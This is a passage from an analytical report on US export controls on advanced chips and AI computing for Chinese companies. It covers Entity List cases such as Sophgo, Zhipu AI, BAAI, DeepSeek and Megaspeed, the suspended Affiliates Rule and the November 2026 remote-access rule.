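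The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2025), a trade association, objected to BIS that information about who owns a customer is often incomplete or unobtainable. It said its members had responded by halting sales well beyond the companies the rule was meant for, including sales of medical goods. It proposed holding suppliers liable only for what they knew and protecting those that had made commercially reasonable checks within the past year. It also asked BIS to publish a list of known affiliates.

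The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2025) objected to strict liability, under which an honest mistake about ownership is still a violation. It added that taking ownership records out of some countries can expose an American company to legal trouble there. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) urged BIS to avoid controls that the United States imposes alone.

These objections are strongest for companies that sell cheap, ordinary parts to thousands of customers. A company that sells AI servers worth millions of dollars can reasonably require ownership documents from the buyer before shipping.

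The rule is also weak because it is based only on ownership, not other forms of control. It does not cover American companies owned by listed ones, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New 50 Percent Rule*, so it would have missed Aivres even if Inspur had kept the whole company. Nettrix has never disclosed its shareholders, and its known ties to Sugon were through people and business. Inspur Group controls Inspur Electronic Information Industry, its main server company, with only about a third of the shares, so the rule would probably have missed that company too. It would have been much more effective against a wholly owned subsidiary set up in Hong Kong soon after a listing.

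The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. On October 30, 2025, the United States announced a one-year pause as part of a trade deal in which China suspended its new export controls on rare earths. Egan, Fisch and colleagues note in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the suspension, effective November 10, also covered affiliates of listed companies from other countries. BIS wrote the suspension so that the rule would return automatically after a year.

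The November 2026 extension runs through January 10, 2027. Newsroom America's *USTR Pushes Three Section 301 Deadlines Into 2027* (2026) gives the same date as the scheduled end of the US-China trade truce. BIS wrote in its extension notice that it had still not considered the public comments on the rule, which suggests that the rule's return depends more on the trade talks than on the exporters' arguments.

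### Biren and Moore Threads

Server makers can also switch to Chinese processors. Sugon has gradually moved to chips from Hygon and Loongson, but Asia Times reported in August 2024 that Samsung and GlobalFoundries made Hygon's processors and that TSMC's plant in Nanjing made a Loongson model. Both designers already had Footnote 4 on their entries, so continuing to make these chips would probably have required US licenses. The article may describe arrangements from before the restrictions.

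Biren, of Shanghai, and Moore Threads, of Beijing, design graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed them in October 2023 on unusually broad grounds. It wrote that they were involved in developing advanced computing chips, which can provide AI capabilities that further weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance (BIS, 2023). It based the listings on the companies' ordinary business and did not name a military customer or allege an illicit purchase.

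Biren had already lost its main foundry, TSMC, which suspended production of Biren's advanced chips after BIS issued the country-wide chip controls, according to press reports in October 2022. Biren could still have ordered slower chips below the performance thresholds, but the 2023 listing largely closed off that option because Footnote 4 applies regardless of a chip's speed. Moore Threads probably had more to lose from the footnote because it also sold graphics cards for ordinary PCs, which the thresholds were less likely to affect.

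Both companies kept selling and have since raised money on the stock market. Moore Threads went public in Shanghai in December 2025. It reported in its prospectus revenue of 124 million yuan in 2023, 438 million in 2024 and 702 million in the first half of 2025. In January 2026 it forecast revenue of 1.45 to 1.52 billion yuan for 2025 and a loss of about 1 billion. Biren, whose shares began trading in Hong Kong that month, had revenue of 62 million yuan in 2023 and 337 million in 2024, but only 59 million in the first half of 2025.

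Some of the chips sold may have been in stock before the listing, and others may have come from Chinese foundries, but revenue figures do not show where they were made. The sales were also small. Moore Threads' 2024 revenue was about $60 million, while Nvidia's revenue from China in the fiscal year to January 2025 was about $17 billion. The listing did not put either company out of business, but it probably held back production just as Chinese demand for alternatives to Nvidia was growing.

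### Sophgo and the TSMC chip in Huawei's processor

Sophgo, a Beijing chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain, was an ordinary TSMC customer until late 2024. The rule behind footnote 1 had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor that combines several chips in one package, and found a chip made by TSMC. The chip matched one that Sophgo had ordered, according to Malay Mail, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo said on its website that it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

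The match is good evidence that chips made to Sophgo's order reached Huawei, but it does not establish who passed them on or whether Sophgo knew. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worded its accusation accordingly, writing in its January 2025 *Additions to the Entity List* that Sophgo and its related companies, two of them in Singapore, "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei." It stated more firmly that they supplied Chinese public security bodies and supported the development of advanced chips. Malay Mail went further than BIS, reporting that the chip's use in the Huawei processor was illegal.

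If Huawei obtained the chips through Sophgo without a license, the transfers broke US export rules. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design, most of which probably went to Huawei. The listing came too late to stop the transfers, but it made it much harder for Sophgo to place orders with another foreign foundry.

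In November 2024 the United States also ordered TSMC to halt shipments of certain advanced chips, two months before it introduced the licensing presumption for all foundries. Press reports in April 2025 put the possible penalty against TSMC at $1 billion or more, but the investigation has apparently not led to a public penalty. The outcome may depend largely on whether TSMC knew, or should have known, where Sophgo's chips were going, because the foreign-made chip rule for Huawei applies only to a supplier with such knowledge.

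## AI developers and overseas computing suppliers, 2025 to 2026

A restriction on hardware deliveries may barely affect a company that trains AI models, because it can rent time on someone else's machines. Zhipu AI, which BIS listed in January 2025, was therefore harder to restrict than Inspur or Sophgo, since server makers and chip designers have to take delivery of hardware. In November 2026 the US government turned to the suppliers, restricting overseas data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies and listing seven companies in Southeast Asia over the risk that they would pass chips on.

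### Zhipu AI

Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University in 2019. It released an open-source Chinese-English model in 2022 and the chatbot ChatGLM a year later. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it listed Zhipu and nine related companies because they advance China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. BIS published no supporting evidence and named no military customer or project. It was more specific about the only other company in the same rule, which it accused of co-developing lithography technology for advanced chip plants.

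BIS objected to Zhipu's research itself. It had accused Inspur of acquiring American goods, but it made no such accusation against Zhipu. Because the ten entries lack Footnote 4, Zhipu could generally still obtain less powerful foreign-made parts.

Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis. It also said the listing would not significantly affect its business because it had all the core technology it needed, as Zhang reported in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist...* (2025). This forecast has held up for sales. In the prospectus for its January 2026 share listing in Hong Kong, Zhipu reported revenue of 312 million yuan in 2024 and 191 million in the first half of 2025, more than four times the figure for the first half of 2024. It also kept releasing larger models. GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training),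 about twice as many as GLM-4.5, released seven months earlier.

According to its prospectus, Zhipu spent about 1.55 billion yuan on computing services in 2024, or about 70 percent of its research and development spending. A company that buys computing as a service can keep using Nvidia chips that a Chinese cloud provider already owns. But in January 2026 Zhipu had to limit new subscriptions to its coding service because demand exceeded its capacity. Chinese developers not on the Entity List were also short of chips, so the country-wide controls probably explain more of the shortage than Zhipu's listing does.

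Zhipu has partly switched to Chinese chips. It adapted GLM-4.6, released in September 2025, to run on Cambricon and Moore Threads processors. In January 2026 it announced that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend processors. Training a model takes far more coordinated computing than running a finished one (inference), so GLM-Image is stronger evidence of a switch than GLM-4.6, though it is much smaller than GLM-5. Zhipu named Huawei, Moore Threads and Cambricon among the suppliers of inference chips for GLM-5. Some outlets reported that Huawei chips had also trained GLM-5, but Zhipu did not claim this in that statement.

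Zhipu's listing began to matter more in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) started reviewing license applications for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case for buyers in China, instead of presuming denial. The conditions in the Federal Register exclude sales that other end-user controls prohibit. They also require the recipient to screen its customers and prevent remote access by unauthorized parties, such as those restricted under the part of the regulations that contains the Entity List. An unlisted rival could therefore hope to buy H200s under license, or rent them from a Chinese cloud provider that had bought them, but Zhipu could not expect to do either.

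### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

In March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit research institute, and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, a company with an address on the same floor. BIS accused both of acquiring and trying to acquire US-origin items in support of China's military modernization, and wrote that they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes." The accusation was more specific than the one against Zhipu, but BIS again identified no particular model, chip or purchase. BAAI called the accusation baseless and demanded that the United States withdraw the listing.

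Both entries carry Footnote 4 and a presumption of denial for license applications. The alleged chip development probably explains the footnote. Little is publicly known about what hardware BAAI has obtained since the listing. BAAI has continued to develop FlagOS, open-source software that lets the same model run on chips from different makers, including several Chinese ones. It began that work before the listing, so the work is weak evidence that the listing caused BAAI to switch chips.

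### DeepSeek, CXMT and the withheld listings

DeepSeek, whose low-cost model startled the American technology industry in January 2025, is better known abroad than Zhipu or BAAI but is not on the Entity List. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the administration then held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

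A committee vote restricts no one until BIS publishes the entry. According to a source cited in Qi Qian (2026), *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. BIS had by then added no names at all since October 2025, which a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the longest gap in more than a decade. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule came out of the same trade talks. In response to the report, BIS said only that it routinely used many tools, including the Entity List.

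The accusations against DeepSeek are more serious than those against many companies on the list. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips. These claims come from one official, and no evidence for them has been published. The state newspaper Global Times reported in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) that China's foreign ministry responded to the news of the withheld listings by urging the United States to stop politicizing trade and technology.

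The decision appears to stand, as neither DeepSeek nor CXMT was among the seven companies BIS added in November 2026, all of which had entries in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. DeepSeek can still buy ordinary American servers and software without the license that Zhipu needs, and it can apply for H200s on better terms. A company's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that the US government considers it harmless.

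### Chips that Chinese companies bought or rented abroad

Before November 2026, a supplier needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but the subsidiary could usually rent them without one. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of chip controls from the last days of the Biden administration. Some sellers then began to doubt that they still needed licenses. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that the license requirement for sales, which dates from 2023, had remained in force throughout (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). This left open whether Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries had meanwhile bought advanced processors, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, without licenses (Quartz, 2026). On BIS's reading,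 any such purchases broke the rules, though a seller could argue that the government's announcement had caused confusion.

The case for rentals rested partly on a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley infers from those opinions that data centers could lawfully offer remote access even to customers in countries where shipping the chips would have required a license.

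### The remote-access rule

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrowed that freedom. In a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of attributing the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

The rule controls the chips in the data center and does not treat renting them out as an export. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing to Chinese companies, whether or not those companies are on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster notes that the same requirement applies when chips already installed are switched to this use, even if their current holder had no part in the original sale.

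"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, leaving aside a shortcut that skips zeros:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

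The threshold is thus about 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. For the newer B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000, it is 333 chips. The 36,000 Blackwell chips that ByteDance reportedly planned to use in Malaysia would be more than 100 times the threshold.

A Chinese developer can still do useful work below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed. That run would take about five months on 758 H800s. Training much larger models, or running the many experiments that precede a final run, would be impractical with so few chips.

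A developer might also rent a few hundred chips at each of several sites. The rule partly covers this by counting together "linked data centers" that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Unlinked sites count separately, but a single training run is hard to split among them because the chips must constantly exchange results. Separate sites are better suited to answering users' questions with a finished model.

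Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that shoppers and social media users see, are exempt. The exemption could matter a good deal to ByteDance and Alibaba. It may also be difficult to enforce, because chips used to rank videos can also train language models.

The separate license requirement for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia also applies to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in all five countries. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the exemption for US-headquartered companies depends on the exporters filing monthly reports.

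Data centers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license for existing services. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions."

The two advisory opinions considerably strengthen the data centers' case that earlier rentals were legal, because BIS would be penalizing conduct it had twice described as outside its regulations. A data center that obtained its chips through false statements about who would use them would still have broken the rules, even if the rental itself was legal. In May 2025 BIS had also warned that supplying chips to train models for Chinese customers could require a license if the supplier knew the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

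### The possible delay to GLM-5.5

Reuters reported that the remote-access rule could delay GLM-5.5, a forthcoming Zhipu model. This is the best indication so far that Zhipu has relied on overseas computing. Zhipu does not design chips, so the rule is unlikely to delay its model unless the company was renting, or planning to rent, the data center capacity that the rule restricts. If so, Zhipu had lawful access to advanced American chips for almost two years despite its listing, at least on the usual reading of the earlier rules. The report is a forecast, and Zhipu's suppliers may still obtain licenses.

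Some accounts blame a delay on American AI developers, which have been using their terms of service and technical defenses to block attempts at distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. Neither the Entity List nor the remote-access rule governs distillation, and more chips would not remove this obstacle.

### Megaspeed and Apex

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company spun off from the Chinese gaming business 7Road, was a major Nvidia customer. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. That same month, US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the criminal part of the investigation. This account comes from a joint statement by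 the two departments, which Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) summarizes.

BIS listed Megaspeed on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China. Congressional pressure had grown that month after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over personal conduct that included a relationship with Alice Huang. He returned hours before BIS posted the listing.

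The other six companies are Megaspeed's parent Swiftdata, three subsidiaries in Malaysia, one in Thailand, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS listed all seven, citing a "significant risk" of involvement in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorized uses or users. It did not allege that any of them had diverted a chip, and there is no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Megaspeed had previously denied wrongdoing and said it complied with all applicable laws.

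Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous," said Apex had never diverted chips subject to US restrictions, and promised to "seek all legal avenues" (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). The denial does not fully answer the accusation, which concerns what Apex might do. A court challenge would also be difficult, because the statute behind the export rules exempts BIS's decisions from the usual grounds for judicial review.

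Corporate records suggest why BIS connected Apex with Megaspeed. Liang reports that in a June 2024 agreement, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex as security for contractual obligations. A lender might demand such a pledge, as might a customer that had prepaid for rented computing. The agreement is good evidence of a financial relationship between the two groups, but it does not show that any equipment went to China.

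The seven entries carry a presumption of denial but no Footnote 4 designation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether BIS could stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips made outside the United States without that designation. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that BIS rejected this, saying existing regulations already cover foreign-made AI chips. BIS has the better argument, because the separate foreign direct product rule for advanced chips applies worldwide and Megaspeed's business is renting out Nvidia's best hardware.

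Four days earlier, the remote-access rule had introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. For those chips, the listing mainly replaced case-by-case review with a presumption of denial. It also extended the license requirement to ordinary American goods. The listing does not apply to Alibaba itself, because a subsidiary's listing does not extend to its parent.
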